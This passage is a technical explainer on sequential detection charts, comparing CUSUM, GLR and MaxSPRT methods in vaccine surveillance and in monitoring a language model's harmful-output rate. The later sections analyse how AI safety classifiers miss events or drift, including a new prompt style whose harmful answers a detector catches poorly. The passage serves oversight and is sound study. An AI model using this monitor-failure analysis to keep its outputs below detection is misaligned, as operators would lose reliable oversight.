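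Lee, Wang and colleagues (2012), in *GLR Charts for Monitoring Multiple Proportions*, measured how much faster a CUSUM detects a change in the direction it was designed for than a GLR chart does. They sorted items into good, fair and bad, with in-control probabilities of 65%, 25% and 10%, and set every chart to give a false alarm about every 280 items. When the probabilities changed to about 45%, 30% and 25%, as the CUSUM was designed to detect, it took 21.6 items on average to signal and the GLR chart took 33.5, or 55% more. For a smaller change in the same direction, to 60%, 26% and 14%, the CUSUM took 96 items on average and the GLR chart 162.

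The ranking reversed when the change went in another direction. In one case, bad items rose to 23% while fair items almost disappeared. The GLR chart detected this after 20 items and the CUSUM chart after 68. With three categories, a designer can misjudge the direction of the change as well as its size, so this result overstates the GLR chart's advantage for a single event rate that can only rise.

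Lee and colleagues also tested a process with 99.4% good items, where the GLR chart beat the CUSUM even for the size of rise the CUSUM was designed to detect. They measured all run lengths from the start of monitoring. No chart can beat a correctly tuned CUSUM in the worst case, so their GLR chart must be slower than its published figure when the rise begins with the chart in some other position.

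*CGR-CUSUM* makes the stronger claim, based on approximate formulas, that a chart that estimates the ratio is faster than one with a fixed design ratio whenever the design ratio is wrong. However, the formulas give both charts the same threshold. A chart that can choose the most favourable ratio climbs higher when the rate hasn't changed, so it needs a higher threshold to give equally few false alarms, which reduces its speed advantage. *CGR-CUSUM* also acknowledges that the estimate takes time to settle, which can make its chart slower than a CUSUM with the right ratio.

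### Running several CUSUMs together

A simpler option is to run a few CUSUMs tuned to different rises and act on whichever signals first. The combined false-alarm rate is at most the sum of the charts' separate rates. The language model's operator could run three charts, tuned to a doubling, a fivefold rise and a tenfold rise, and allow each chart one false alarm per 300 million outputs. Their thresholds would be about 9.5, 5.2 and 4.0 events.

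| Rise | CUSUM tuned to that rise | Three CUSUMs together | GLR chart capped at tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 1.2 million | at most 1.5 million | about 1.9 million |
| Fivefold | 170,000 | at most 200,000 | about 190,000 |
| Tenfold | 57,000 | at most 65,000 | about 58,000 |

The three charts are at most 14% to 23% slower than a CUSUM designed for the actual raised rate. The true slowdown is somewhat smaller, because the same bursts of events often set off more than one chart, so the operator could lower the thresholds a little. The three charts detect a doubling of the rate faster than the GLR chart because each has its own threshold, but the GLR chart is slightly better for the larger rises.

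*CGR-CUSUM* lists as an advantage of an estimated-rate chart that it needs only one chart, whereas a set of CUSUMs covers a finite range of possible rises. That advantage seems small here, since updating three CUSUMs at each harmful output takes three subtractions and three additions. The designer of the set must decide which rises matter, but setting the cap on a GLR chart requires a similar decision.

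### Updating or averaging the design rate

An adaptive CUSUM keeps a single running sum but updates p1 from recent data. Suppose the last few gaps between harmful outputs averaged 25,000, which suggests a rate ratio R̂ of 4. If the next gap contains Y expected baseline events, it scores

ln(R̂) − (R̂ − 1) × Y

A gap of 10,000 outputs has Y = 0.1, so its score is 1.39 − 0.30 = 1.09. The chart then uses this gap to update R̂ before scoring the next one.

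A few gaps give a poor estimate: the average of five has a standard error of about 45%. If the rate has doubled and R̂ is 2, each event adds 0.19 to the score on average. If R̂ is 3, each event adds only about half as much, and at 3.5 it adds almost nothing. Averaging over more gaps makes the estimate steadier but slower to respond to a large rise.

Parakulum and Li (2025), in *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data*, use an adaptive chart to monitor pairs of related failure times, such as those of two components on the same circuit board. Their chart updates as soon as either component fails. They first convert each failure time into a waiting time that is exponential with mean 1 when the process is in control. In most of the cases they consider, the waiting times are still exponential after a change but have an unknown rate, so the problem becomes much like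 detecting a rise of unknown size in one stream.

In nearly all the simulations, the adaptive chart beat an earlier chart that treated each failure time separately. This is good evidence for using past observations, but it doesn't show that adapting p1 is better than choosing a sensible fixed value. Showing that would require a comparison with ordinary CUSUMs.

Another approach is to average the likelihood ratio over several possible design rates. For the stretch of four harmful outputs in 60,000 from the earlier example, the data are about 9 times as probable under a doubled rate as under the baseline, 57 times under a fivefold rate and 45 times under a tenfold rate. With equal weights, the average is 37. The GLR chart would use the best-fitting rate, which gives a ratio of 66.

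The average is never less than a third of the largest of the three ratios, so the mixture loses at most ln(3) ≈ 1.1 in log-likelihood compared with a chart that uses only the right ratio. Making up that loss takes about 280,000 outputs after the rate doubles, but only 8,000 after it rises tenfold. An operator who thinks small rises are more likely, or more important to catch, can give them more weight in the mixture.

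### Adding up the starting points

The Shiryaev–Roberts chart treats the unknown starting point in a similar way. It adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible starting points, where a CUSUM keeps only the largest. (Kenett and Pollak, who corrected the Sets method's false-alarm formula, are among the statisticians who have applied it to rare events.) A single running total V is enough:

V_n = (1 + V_(n−1)) × (likelihood ratio of observation n)

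The likelihood ratios are the same as in the CUSUM. If the language model's chart is tuned to detect a doubling of the rate, V settles near 100,000 during a long run without harmful outputs and doubles at each harmful output.

Its false-alarm rate is easy to control. While the rate of harmful outputs is at its baseline, each likelihood ratio has a mean of 1, so the mean of V after n observations is n. The mean of V when the alarm comes therefore equals the mean number of observations up to the alarm. Since V is at least as high as the threshold when the alarm comes, the in-control ARL is also at least as high as the threshold. With a threshold of 100 million, false alarms are at least 100 million outputs apart on average. The actual figure is about 126 million, because the last harmful output usually carries V past the threshold.

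The proof requires only that the likelihood ratio have a mean of at most 1 when the rate has not risen. Statisticians call a non-negative quantity with this property an e-value. An e-detector uses e-values in place of likelihood ratios, so it keeps the guarantee without needing a full statistical model.

For yes/no outcomes, a suitable factor for each observation is

1 + b × (X − p0)

where X is 1 for an event and 0 otherwise, and b is a number between 0 and 1/p0 that the designer chooses before seeing X. If the chance of an event is p0 or less, the mean of this factor is at most 1. Setting b to (p1 − p0)/(p0(1 − p0)) gives the ordinary likelihood ratio, so the Shiryaev–Roberts chart is itself an e-detector. The designer may also update b from past data, or average over several values, and the guarantee still holds. It doesn't hold for the GLR statistic, which uses each observation to choose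 the rate that it then scores that observation with.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses a related tool to stop AI agents that are failing at a task. It multiplies the evidence from successive steps into a running value called an e-process. When nothing is wrong, an exact e-process has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α, by Ville's inequality. A threshold of 20 therefore limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, however long the task lasts. *E-valuator* has to estimate the likelihood ratio from labelled examples, so its process isn't exact, and it sets the threshold from a separate set of examples.

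A single e-process suits a task with a clear beginning, but it would work badly for long-term monitoring. If the language model ran normally for 100 million outputs, an e-process tuned to detect a doubling of the event rate would fall so far that it would need about 80 million outputs at the doubled rate to return to its starting value. An e-detector avoids this by starting a new e-process at every observation and adding the e-processes together.

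E-detectors require the chance of an event, given everything that has happened so far, to stay at or below p0, but the observations don't have to be independent. A user who keeps resending a successful harmful prompt breaks this condition, because after the first harmful output the next one is far more likely than 1 in 100,000. The guarantee then fails, even if the long-run average rate hasn't changed.

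## Maximized sequential probability ratio tests in vaccine safety

If a new vaccine causes seizures, it has done so since the first dose, so investigators can monitor it with a sequential test. Such a test starts on a known date, allows repeated looks at the data and ends at a planned point. Unlike a GLR chart, it involves no search for the time when the rate rose. The Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD), a project of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), pioneered this kind of monitoring with weekly data from electronic health records. Clinical trials can't replace such monitoring, because they are often too small to show a rare reaction and may exclude the people most at risk, such as the frail.

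### Wald's test and the guess it needs

Suppose c events have occurred among vaccinated people, when the baseline rate for people of their age and sex would give μ (mu) events on average. Vaccine researchers call the rate ratio the relative risk. For an assumed relative risk R1, the log-likelihood ratio is

c × ln(R1) − (R1 − 1) × μ

Wald's test ends with a signal if this total reaches the upper limit, and with a finding of no increase if it reaches the lower one. Wald set the upper limit at about ln((1 − β)/α) and the lower limit at about ln(β/(1 − α)) to keep the chance of a false signal near α and the chance of missing a true risk of R1 near β. For α = 5% and β = 10%, the limits are 2.89 and −2.25.

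Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, reports that the VSD's developers first chose Wald's test because it allowed weekly testing and seemed more sensitive than the alternatives. Its weakness is that the designer must guess R1. If the designer assumes a fivefold risk but the vaccine only doubles it, two events occur on average for each one expected. Those two events add 3.22 to the total, while the expected event subtracts 4. The total therefore tends to fall, and by Wald's approximations the test stops with the wrong conclusion, that the vaccine does not raise the risk, about three times in four. A CUSUM with the same wrong design rate would be slow to signal, but it would reset at zero and continue.

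### Using the risk that fits best

In 2011 Martin Kulldorff and colleagues published the maximized sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT), which replaces the guess with an estimate. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, set out the derivation. For a relative risk R, the slope of the log-likelihood ratio is c/R − μ, which is zero when R = c/μ, so the best-fitting relative risk is simply observed events divided by expected ones. Substituting that value gives the GLR chart's formula for rare events, but with the start fixed at the first dose:

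statistic = c × ln(c/μ) − (c − μ) if c is greater than μ, and 0 otherwise

The monitors announce a signal when the statistic reaches a critical value. If μ reaches a preset limit T first, they stop without one.

With five events observed and one expected, the estimated relative risk is 5 and the test statistic is 5 × ln(5) − 4 = 4.05. This produces a signal if monitoring was planned to end at 150 expected events, where the critical value is 4.03, but not at 200, where it is 4.07. These critical values limit the chance of a false signal over the whole monitoring period to 5%. A single test at the 5% level would have a critical value of only about 1.35.

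| Limit T | Critical value | Chance of detecting a relative risk of 1.5 | Chance of detecting a relative risk of 2 | Mean expected events before a signal, relative risk of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.30 | 19% | 45% | 2.1 |
| 20 | 3.63 | 45% | 92% | 7.0 |
| 50 | 3.82 | 80% | over 99.9% | 8.9 |
| 100 | 3.95 | 98% | over 99.9% | 9.3 |
| 200 | 4.07 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 9.6 |

The last column covers only the runs that end in a signal, and at T = 5 more than half of the doublings go undetected, so the short average there is not an advantage. Kulldorff and Silva argue that extending surveillance is cheap once the system exists, and that the number of people observed when nothing is wrong matters less than power or speed. Priorities differ in a clinical trial because recruiting each patient is costly.

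The test needs a time limit, T, because chance alone would eventually carry the statistic past any fixed critical value. But raising T from 100 to 1,000 raises the critical value only from 3.95 to 4.32.

### Waiting for a fourth event

As with a CUSUM, only an event can trigger a signal. Each number of events therefore has a largest μ at which the statistic still reaches the critical value. This table gives those limits for T = 20, first for the ordinary test and then for one that can't signal before the fourth event.

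| Events observed | Signal if expected events are at most | The same with a minimum of four events |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | no signal |
| 2 | 0.13 | no signal |
| 3 | 0.37 | no signal |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 1.11 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 10.2 | 10.7 |

The limits also make it possible to calculate an exact critical value. A computer works out the limits for a trial value, then tracks the probability of each event count from one limit to the next and adds up the probability of a signal. It adjusts the trial value until the total probability of a signal is 5%.

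In the ordinary test, a single event triggers a signal if it occurs before the expected number of events reaches 0.01. For the language model, that would be one harmful output among the first 987. If the event rate has not risen, the chance of such a signal is about 1%, a fifth of the 5% allowed for false signals. Signals at the first, second or third event together account for about 2.1 of the 5 percentage points.

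Some monitors avoided signals based on only one or two events by requiring at least two or three, but they left the critical value unchanged and so did not use all of the allowed type I error. Kulldorff and Silva lower the critical value, from 3.63 to 3.18 for a minimum of four events at T = 20, which makes later signals easier to reach. With a true relative risk of 2, a minimum of three events raises the power from 92.1% to 93.6% and shortens the average time to a signal from 6.96 to 6.62 expected events.

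Requiring a minimum number of events before a signal brings modest gains and takes no extra resources, but a large minimum delays the detection of large risks. If the vaccine multiplies the risk by ten, the ordinary test signals after 0.28 expected events on average, compared with 0.60 when the minimum is six events and 1.00 when it is ten. Kulldorff and Silva recommend a minimum of four and consider anything from three to six reasonable.

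Starting surveillance late is less attractive because the test can't signal before it starts. If the first analysis is delayed until three events are expected, the average time to detect a tenfold risk rises from 0.28 to 3.00 expected events. Kulldorff and Silva provide critical values for a delayed start but see no reason to delay on purpose.

### When the expected number is uncertain

The Poisson version treats μ as known, and Davis describes a case where this caused serious problems. As a trial run, the VSD's developers looked at vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Earlier studies had led them to expect more seizures after the older whole-cell type than after the acellular type that replaced it, but they found the opposite. The number of recorded seizures had risen strongly over the years, most likely because the participating organisations had become better at collecting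 data, and this would have made the newer vaccine look worse.

A self-controlled comparison avoids most of this problem. The analyst counts events in a risk period soon after vaccination and in a comparison period for the same people, often a little later. If the comparison period is z times as long as the risk period and the vaccine has no effect, each event has probability p = 1/(1 + z) of falling in the risk period. With c of n events there, and c/n greater than p, the binomial MaxSPRT uses

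c × ln((c/n)/p) + (n − c) × ln((1 − c/n)/(1 − p))

Long-term changes in record keeping affect both periods about equally, so they largely cancel out. The drawback is that the comparison count is also subject to chance. If the two periods are equally long, four events all in the risk period are not enough for a signal, because a harmless vaccine would produce that pattern one time in sixteen.

Nieminen (2017), in *Vaccine safety surveillance with self-controlled study designs*, applied the binomial version to febrile seizures after measles-mumps-rubella (MMR) vaccination, using past Finnish records. The risk period was days 0 to 13 after vaccination and the comparison period was days 14 to 41, so a third of the seizures should have fallen in the risk period if the vaccine had no effect. The test signalled at an estimated relative rate of 1.59, which corresponds to about 44% of the seizures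 falling in the risk period. Febrile seizures are a known effect of this vaccine, so the signal served as a check on the method. In simulations, badly chosen periods reduced the test's power. A risk period that is too long dilutes the excess with ordinary events, and one that is too short misses part of it.

*A conditional maximized sequential probability ratio test for pharmacovigilance* (Li and Kulldorff, 2010) addresses cases with no suitable comparison period and only a small historical record. Its test treats the historical count as random instead of using it to calculate exact expectations. Suppose again that five events occur where the historical record predicts one. The log-likelihood ratio is 4.05 if the prediction is exact. Allowing for uncertainty in the historical count lowers the ratio to 3.97 if the prediction comes from 100 past events, and to 3.39 if it comes from ten. The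 conditional test needs its own critical values, which *Exact conditional maximized sequential probability ratio test adjusted for covariates* (2019) derives exactly for continuous testing and for testing at intervals.

None of these versions removes bias that affects the vaccinated group alone, such as that caused by people postponing vaccination when they feel ill. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (2022) combines MaxSPRT with empirical calibration, which estimates such bias from outcomes the vaccine is believed not to affect. If several of those outcomes also appear to rise after vaccination, a similar rise in seizures is weaker evidence that the vaccine causes them.

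### How often to look

The critical values in the tables assume that monitors check the statistic at every event, but most data arrive in batches. With the same critical value and fewer checks, the true chance of a false signal is below 5%. A group-sequential design therefore uses a lower critical value that still keeps this chance within 5%. This raises the power for a given T, but a signal has to wait for the next check.

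Silva and Kulldorff compared continuous and group-sequential testing and concluded that monitors should obtain data as often as possible and test whenever new data arrive. Extending T can recover the power lost to extra looks and is usually easy, while a late signal exposes more people to the vaccine's harm.

Many designs use an alpha-spending function to divide the 5% allowance among the looks. If T is 20 and the plan divides the allowance evenly, 1.25 percentage points are available at a first look after five expected events. The chance of 11 or more events is 1.37%, slightly above that limit, and the chance of 12 or more is 0.55%, so a signal requires at least 12 events. The monitors can carry the unused 0.7 points forward to the next look.

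This bookkeeping assumes that earlier data do not change, but a hospital may submit a late claim or correct a diagnosis months afterwards. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* (2026) calls this premise the "anchoring assumption" and proposes a way of spending alpha when earlier data are open to revision. Suppose a signal at the first look requires 12 events and the monitors find 11. If a late record adds a twelfth, they would have signalled at that look with complete data, so the probability they thought they had spent there is no longer correct.

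### Seizures after a combined vaccine

The VSD's best-known success concerns MMRV, a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and varicella (chickenpox). US regulators licensed it in 2005, and in 2006 the government's Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices preferred it to separate MMR and varicella injections. *Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Combination Vaccine and the Risk of Febrile Seizures* (Klein, Fireman and colleagues, 2010) describes what followed.

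From 2007 the Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD) checked six outcomes every week in children aged 12 to 23 months who received the combined measles, mumps, rubella and varicella vaccine (MMRV). For seizures, the VSD used MaxSPRT to compare the number within 42 days of vaccination with the number expected from historical rates after MMR, limiting the chance of a false signal over several years to 5%. After about 43,000 doses, it had a preliminary signal that the risk of febrile seizures was roughly doubled 7 to 10 days after vaccination. The VSD reported this to the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices in February 2008, and the committee withdrew its preference for MMRV.

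Klein and colleagues then checked the signal in 83,107 children who had received MMRV, nearly twice as many as before, and 376,354 who had received the separate vaccines on the same day. On days 7 to 10, the relative risk of a seizure was 1.98 (95% confidence interval 1.43 to 2.73), or one additional febrile seizure per 2,300 doses. Reviewers read 451 medical charts and confirmed 94% of the recorded cases as acute seizures and 87% as febrile seizures. A self-controlled analysis, which did not depend on the historical comparison, gave a similar relative risk of 1.92.

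The same self-controlled analysis gave only 1.3 over the full 42 days, because almost all of the excess came from four of those days. With a narrower risk period, the test would probably have signaled after fewer doses. But the monitors had to choose the period in advance, and a narrow one would have missed a reaction that came later.

Later studies show that the sequential test had detected a real risk, but one confined to the younger children among those studied. CDC's *Rapid Systematic Review of the Safety of MMRV Vaccine* (2025) covers ten studies. One followed 277,774 Canadian children who received either a different manufacturer's combined vaccine or separate injections, and found a relative risk of 1.99 for febrile seizures on days 7 to 10 with the combined vaccine. Another found one febrile seizure on those days after 86,750 doses of MMRV in American children aged four to six.

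### A stroke signal that faded

In late 2022 the VSD produced a signal for ischemic stroke, in which a blockage cuts off blood to part of the brain, among people aged 65 and older who had received Pfizer's bivalent COVID-19 booster. The booster targeted both the original virus and the Omicron variant. According to Klein, Americans aged five and older had received 49.5 million doses of bivalent mRNA boosters by 11 January 2023, so even a small risk could have affected many people.

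Pink Sheet's *Reassuring Safety Inquiry But Botched Comms Leads To Mixed Headlines* reports that the VSD had found 130 strokes within three weeks of about 550,000 vaccinations in this age group, or one per 4,200 people. That rate alone is little evidence of a vaccine risk, because strokes are common at that age. The signal came from comparing strokes in days 1 to 21 after vaccination with those in days 22 to 42.

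*Responses to Common Misconceptions Relating to COVID-19 Variant-Adapted mRNA Vaccines* reports that the signal weakened over eight weeks and met the signalling criteria only intermittently. Vaccinated people in the comparison period also had fewer strokes than people who had not received the booster. The apparent excess may therefore have come partly from an unusually low comparison count. For example, if 130 strokes were normal for each three-week period, but the comparison period had only 90 by chance, the binomial test statistic would be 3.66, close to the critical values in the Poisson table.

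No other monitoring system found a similar excess. FDA (2023), updating its joint announcement with CDC, said that the initial finding had diminished as data accumulated and that the evidence did not support a safety issue. A false alarm is the most likely explanation, although such data can't exclude a very small risk. A signal that later fades does not prove that the method failed, because a programme that monitors many vaccines, outcomes and age groups should expect some false signals. If six independent outcomes each have a 5% chance of a false signal, the chance of at least one is 26%.

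Follow-up is therefore a necessary part of the method, but many published studies omit it. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (2025) reviewed 18 vaccine studies that used rapid cycle analysis, the VSD's name for frequent sequential monitoring. Eleven used some version of MaxSPRT, and ten tested weekly. Only six followed up with a more robust study design. More recent work plans the follow-up from the start. *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* (2025) describes a study of Abrysvo, a vaccine against respiratory syncytial virus. The study begins with MaxSPRT and alpha spending and continues with a cohort study, because the early samples are too small to allow much adjustment for differences between the groups. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* (2026) ran monthly tests against background rates, with sensitivity analyses whenever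 an outcome crossed the threshold.

### A test or a chart

MaxSPRT compares all the events since the first dose with all those expected. This makes it efficient if the risk was present from the start, but inefficient if the risk appears later. Suppose monitors have seen 100 events where they expected 100, and the rate then doubles. If events arrive exactly at the new average pace, after another x expected events they will have seen 100 + 2x in total. The statistic reaches 4 when

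(100 + 2x) × ln((100 + 2x)/(100 + x)) − x = 4

which gives x of about 34. By then 68 more events have occurred. The estimated relative risk is only 168/134, or 1.25, because the uneventful period still counts in full. Had the risk been doubled from the first dose, the statistic would have reached 4 after about 10 expected events.

For the language model, 34 expected baseline events correspond to 3.4 million outputs. The CUSUM tuned to a doubling takes 1.2 million outputs to signal when it starts from zero, however long the model has already run. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because that CUSUM has a 63% chance of a false alarm in its first 1,000 expected baseline events, while MaxSPRT limits the chance of any false signal before T to 5% and gives no guarantee after T.

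Raising the CUSUM's threshold can bring the two guarantees closer. For the CUSUM also to have only a 5% chance of a false alarm in the first 1,000 expected baseline events, its in-control ARL must be about 19,500 expected baseline events. The table compares the two rules with the CUSUM at this higher threshold. The comparison is approximate because the CUSUM delays come from the diffusion formula for a chart at zero, and the MaxSPRT delays assume that events arrive exactly at their average pace.

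| Expected baseline events before the rate doubles | Further expected baseline events to a MaxSPRT signal | Further expected baseline events to a CUSUM alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 20 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 36 | 20 |
| 500 | 72 | 20 |

MaxSPRT is faster at first because it allows for only one starting time, while the CUSUM must limit false alarms from chance runs of events that could begin at any time. This advantage disappears by the time 20 events are expected at the baseline rate.

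The test is thus suited to detecting a harmful ingredient in a new vaccine, which would raise the risk from the first dose, and a chart to detecting a contaminated production lot, which could raise it years later. Klein and colleagues checked for a lot problem at the VSD's largest site, where children had received MMRV from 113 lots, and found that the extra seizures were not limited to particular lots. Restarting the test at regular intervals would discard old uneventful data, but a rise could still come late in an interval, and each restart would bring a new 5% chance of a false signal.

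## When the detector that labels events makes mistakes

The calculations so far assume that the checker labels every output correctly. A real checker, whether a person or a classifier, makes two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of harmful outputs that it flags, and its false-positive rate, f, is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. If the true rate of harmful outputs is p, the rate of flags is

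q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose the language model's detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, and that 1 in 100,000 outputs is harmful. Among 100,000 outputs, it flags on average 0.9 harmful ones and 100 harmless ones. If the true rate doubles, the flags rise from 100.9 to 101.8 per 100,000. Anyone charting the flags therefore has to detect a rise of only 0.9%, because about 111 of every 112 flags were false positives before the rate doubled.

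### How much evidence the false flags remove

The average score per observation after the rise, D, measures how fast a chart gathers evidence. For rare flags whose rate goes from q0 to q1, it is

D ≈ q1 × ln(q1/q0) − (q1 − q0)

When q1 is only slightly above q0, this is close to (q1 − q0)²/(2 × q0). The difference q1 − q0 is about s × (p1 − p0), so

D ≈ s² × (p1 − p0)² / (2 × q0)

In the example D is 0.00000004 per output, compared with 0.0000039 for perfect labels. Each output therefore carries about one hundredth of the evidence.

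The next table uses the diffusion formulas for a detector with 90% sensitivity. Each chart is tuned to the resulting rise in flags and gives one false alarm per 100 million outputs.

| False-positive rate | Share of flags that are harmful | Evidence of a doubling, relative to perfect labels | Mean delay, doubling | Mean delay, tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (perfect labels) | 100% | 100% | 1.2 million | 56,000 |
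| 1 in a million | 90% | 83% | 1.4 million | 64,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 47% | 48% | 2.2 million | 88,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8% | 9% | 7.5 million | 270,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 1% | 27 million | 1.5 million |

At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, about 540 harmful outputs occur between a doubling of their rate and the alarm. The delay grows 22-fold rather than a hundredfold because chance also pushes the chart up more slowly, which permits a lower threshold. But the delay of 27 million outputs is already more than a quarter of the interval between false alarms.

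For a chart of raw flags to be useful, the false-positive rate should be no higher than the baseline rate of real events, here 1 in 100,000. False flags have little effect when their rate is a tenth of the baseline.

Once false flags far outnumber true ones, D is proportional to s²/f. Raising the sensitivity from 90% to 100% would add less than a quarter to the evidence, while cutting the false-positive rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 would multiply the evidence by nine. A stricter detector can be much better for charting even if it misses many events. With a sensitivity of only 50% and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the chart detects a doubling after about 4.4 million outputs, a sixth as many as with the original detector.

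These delays also assume that the operator knows the baseline flag rate almost exactly. An operator looking for a 0.9% rise might want to know the baseline to within 0.2%, which requires about 250,000 past flags from 250 million outputs.

### What studies of inspection error found

Quality-control researchers have mostly studied inspection error at much higher event rates, where it does less damage. In *A New p-Control Chart with Measurement Error Correction*, Chen and Yang (2022) simulated a chart that plots a weighted average of recent samples. With samples of 20 items and a defect rate that rose from 5% to 6%, the chart took an average of 61 samples to signal when the labels were perfect. It took 69 when inspectors misjudged 1% of both good and defective items, and 97 when they misjudged 5% of both. At the 5% error rate, half of the items marked defective were actually good, but the delay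 was only about 60% longer than with perfect labels.

Chen and Yang propose a correction that solves the flag-rate formula for p:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

In their example, inspectors had marked 11.1% of cardboard orange juice cans as faulty. If the inspectors misjudge 5% of good cans and 5% of faulty cans, the true fault rate is 6.8%. If they misjudge 1% of each, the true rate is 10.3%.

The formula is a sound way to estimate a rate, but when events are rare, a small error in the false-positive rate can make the estimate badly wrong. For the language model, an operator who overestimated the false-positive rate by 1% would calculate a negative rate of harmful outputs.

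Chen and Yang also report that a chart of corrected values detects rises as fast as one with perfect labels. That can't be right when the false-alarm rates are equal. The correction subtracts a constant from each label and divides by another constant, so the corrected chart has the same information as the uncorrected one. If both charts give a false alarm every 370 samples on average, they must signal at the same samples. Chen and Yang's published limits for the 5% case are 1.55 and 2.28 standard deviations above the mean, which would not give equal false-alarm rates on the same mislabelled data.

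An adjustment can still bring the false-alarm rate close to its intended level. *The Application of Multinomial Control Charts for Inspection Error* (Chen, Chang and Chen, 2011) considers a product sorted into three grades of translucence, with samples of 300, and assumes that inspectors put a tenth of the items in a neighbouring grade. A chart that ignored these mistakes had a 42.8% chance of a false alarm at each sample instead of the intended 1%. Basing the chart on the proportions that the inspectors would be expected to report reduced this to 1.5%. Converting the inspectors' counts into estimated true counts reduced it only to 6.4%, probably because the conversion magnifies chance variation. For the language model, the equivalent of using the expected reported proportions is to set the chart's baseline to q0.

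Misses delayed detection more than false positives did in *The Effect of Misclassification Due to Measurement Error on CUSUM Control Charts* (Chakraborty and Khurshid, 2017), which analysed a CUSUM for counts that are always at least one, such as cholera cases per affected household. In one example, the underlying incidence doubles from 0.5 to 1. The paper's approximate formula gives a detection delay of 5.9 observations with perfect classification, 6.2 with 2% false positives, 8.5 with 30% misses and 9.2 with both.

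This ranking depends on the events being common. At a baseline rate of 1 in 100,000, missing 30% of harmful outputs removes about 30% of the evidence, while a false-positive rate of 2% removes more than 99.9% of it.

*Optimal control limits for cumulative count of conforming charts* (2003) reports that, for charts of the gaps between events, the average time to an alarm at first gets longer as the process deteriorates, even when the designer has allowed for inspection error. This is probably because these charts usually also signal when a gap is unusually long, and a slight deterioration removes more of those alarms than it adds alarms for short gaps. The paper proposes choosing limits that make the average run length longest when the process is at its normal level.

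The crude gap rule fails with the language model's detector. At 101 flags per 100,000 outputs, two consecutive outputs are both flagged by chance about once per million outputs. The strictest rule based on a single gap raises an alarm only when two consecutive outputs are flagged, so no such rule can meet a tolerance of one false alarm per 100 million outputs.

### How accurate current detectors are

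Measured error rates for safety classifiers are far higher than 1 in 100,000. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors that stop a language model when a second model's safety score falls below a threshold. Each threshold was set using labelled examples to limit the false-positive rate.

In one test, people had tried to provoke a model into harmful answers, and Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety classifier, caught fewer than 80% of the unsafe conversations. A small model trained specifically for another collection of harmful exchanges caught nearly all of them. Sensitivity therefore seems to depend heavily on how closely the outputs resemble the detector's training data.

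Schirmer and colleagues also tested a model that evaluates each step of a mathematical solution. With a false-positive target of about 30%, it caught over 90% of wrong solutions. The generating model's confidence in its own words, a signal that takes less compute, caught about half. The comparison covered targets from 5% to 50%.

Such rates can be acceptable for deciding whether to interrupt one conversation, particularly where failures are common, as in the mathematics test, where one model solved only 26% of its problems. But these rates are useless for charting a rare event. With a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, a chart of raw flags would take about 81 million outputs to signal after the true rate doubled, compared with 100 million if the true rate had not changed.

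A good detector might have a false-positive rate far below 5% on ordinary traffic, where few people are trying to provoke it, but proving this takes a lot of data. Under the simpler of the two calibration rules that Schirmer and colleagues use, the lowest average false-positive rate that n safe examples can guarantee is 1/(n + 1), and only if the detector flags none of them. Guaranteeing a rate of 1 in 100,000 therefore takes at least 99,999 safe examples.

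### Why a drifting detector is worse than a poor one

If a detector's error rates are constant, the chart takes longer to detect a rise, but its alarms aren't misleading because the operator can account for the errors in the baseline rate. If the error rates change, the operator can't tell from the chart whether the detector or the language model has changed.

If the detector's false-positive rate rises from 1 to 1.1 in 1,000, the flag rate increases by as much as it would if harmful outputs became twelve times as common. A chart tuned to detect a doubling then raises an alarm after about 2.2 million outputs, even though the language model has not changed. Improved record keeping similarly caused an apparent rise in seizures in the Vaccine Safety Datalink's trial run.

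This can happen even if the detector doesn't change. Suppose 20% of the traffic concerns medicine or crime fiction, where the false-positive rate is 3 in 1,000, and the rate elsewhere is 0.5 in 1,000. The overall false-positive rate is then 1 in 1,000. If the share of medicine and crime fiction grows to 24%, the overall rate rises to 1.1 in 1,000.

A fall in sensitivity has the opposite effect. If the true rate doubles from 1 to 2 per 100,000 outputs while sensitivity drops from 90% to 45%, the rate of correctly flagged outputs stays at 0.9 per 100,000, so the chart can't detect the rise even if there are no false flags.

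This combination is quite plausible, because one cause can produce both changes. Users might discover a type of prompt that gets harmful answers in a style that is new to the detector. If that adds one harmful output per 100,000, the true rate doubles. But if the detector catches only a tenth of the added outputs, correct flags rise from 0.9 to 1.0 per 100,000, and the chart would register an 11% rise.

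### Confirming the flagged outputs

The most effective remedy for false flags is to have a second reviewer check every flagged output and to chart only the confirmed events. In *Procedure for Process Control with Inspection Errors*, DePoy Smith and Griffith analyse a more elaborate version from manufacturing. Inspectors classify each item repeatedly and independently, and accept it if a set number of consecutive "good" judgments comes before a set number of consecutive "bad" ones.

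For the language model, the original detector sends the reviewer about 1,009 outputs per million, of which about nine are harmful. If the reviewer instead checked random batches of 1,000 outputs, they would find one harmful output per hundred batches on average. If the reviewer recognises 95% of the harmful outputs and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones, they confirm 0.86 harmful and 1.0 harmless outputs per 100,000 outputs. More than half of the confirmed events are still mistakes, because the reviewer sees so many harmless outputs for each harmful one. Review still raises the evidence per output from 1% to 45% of what perfect labels would give.

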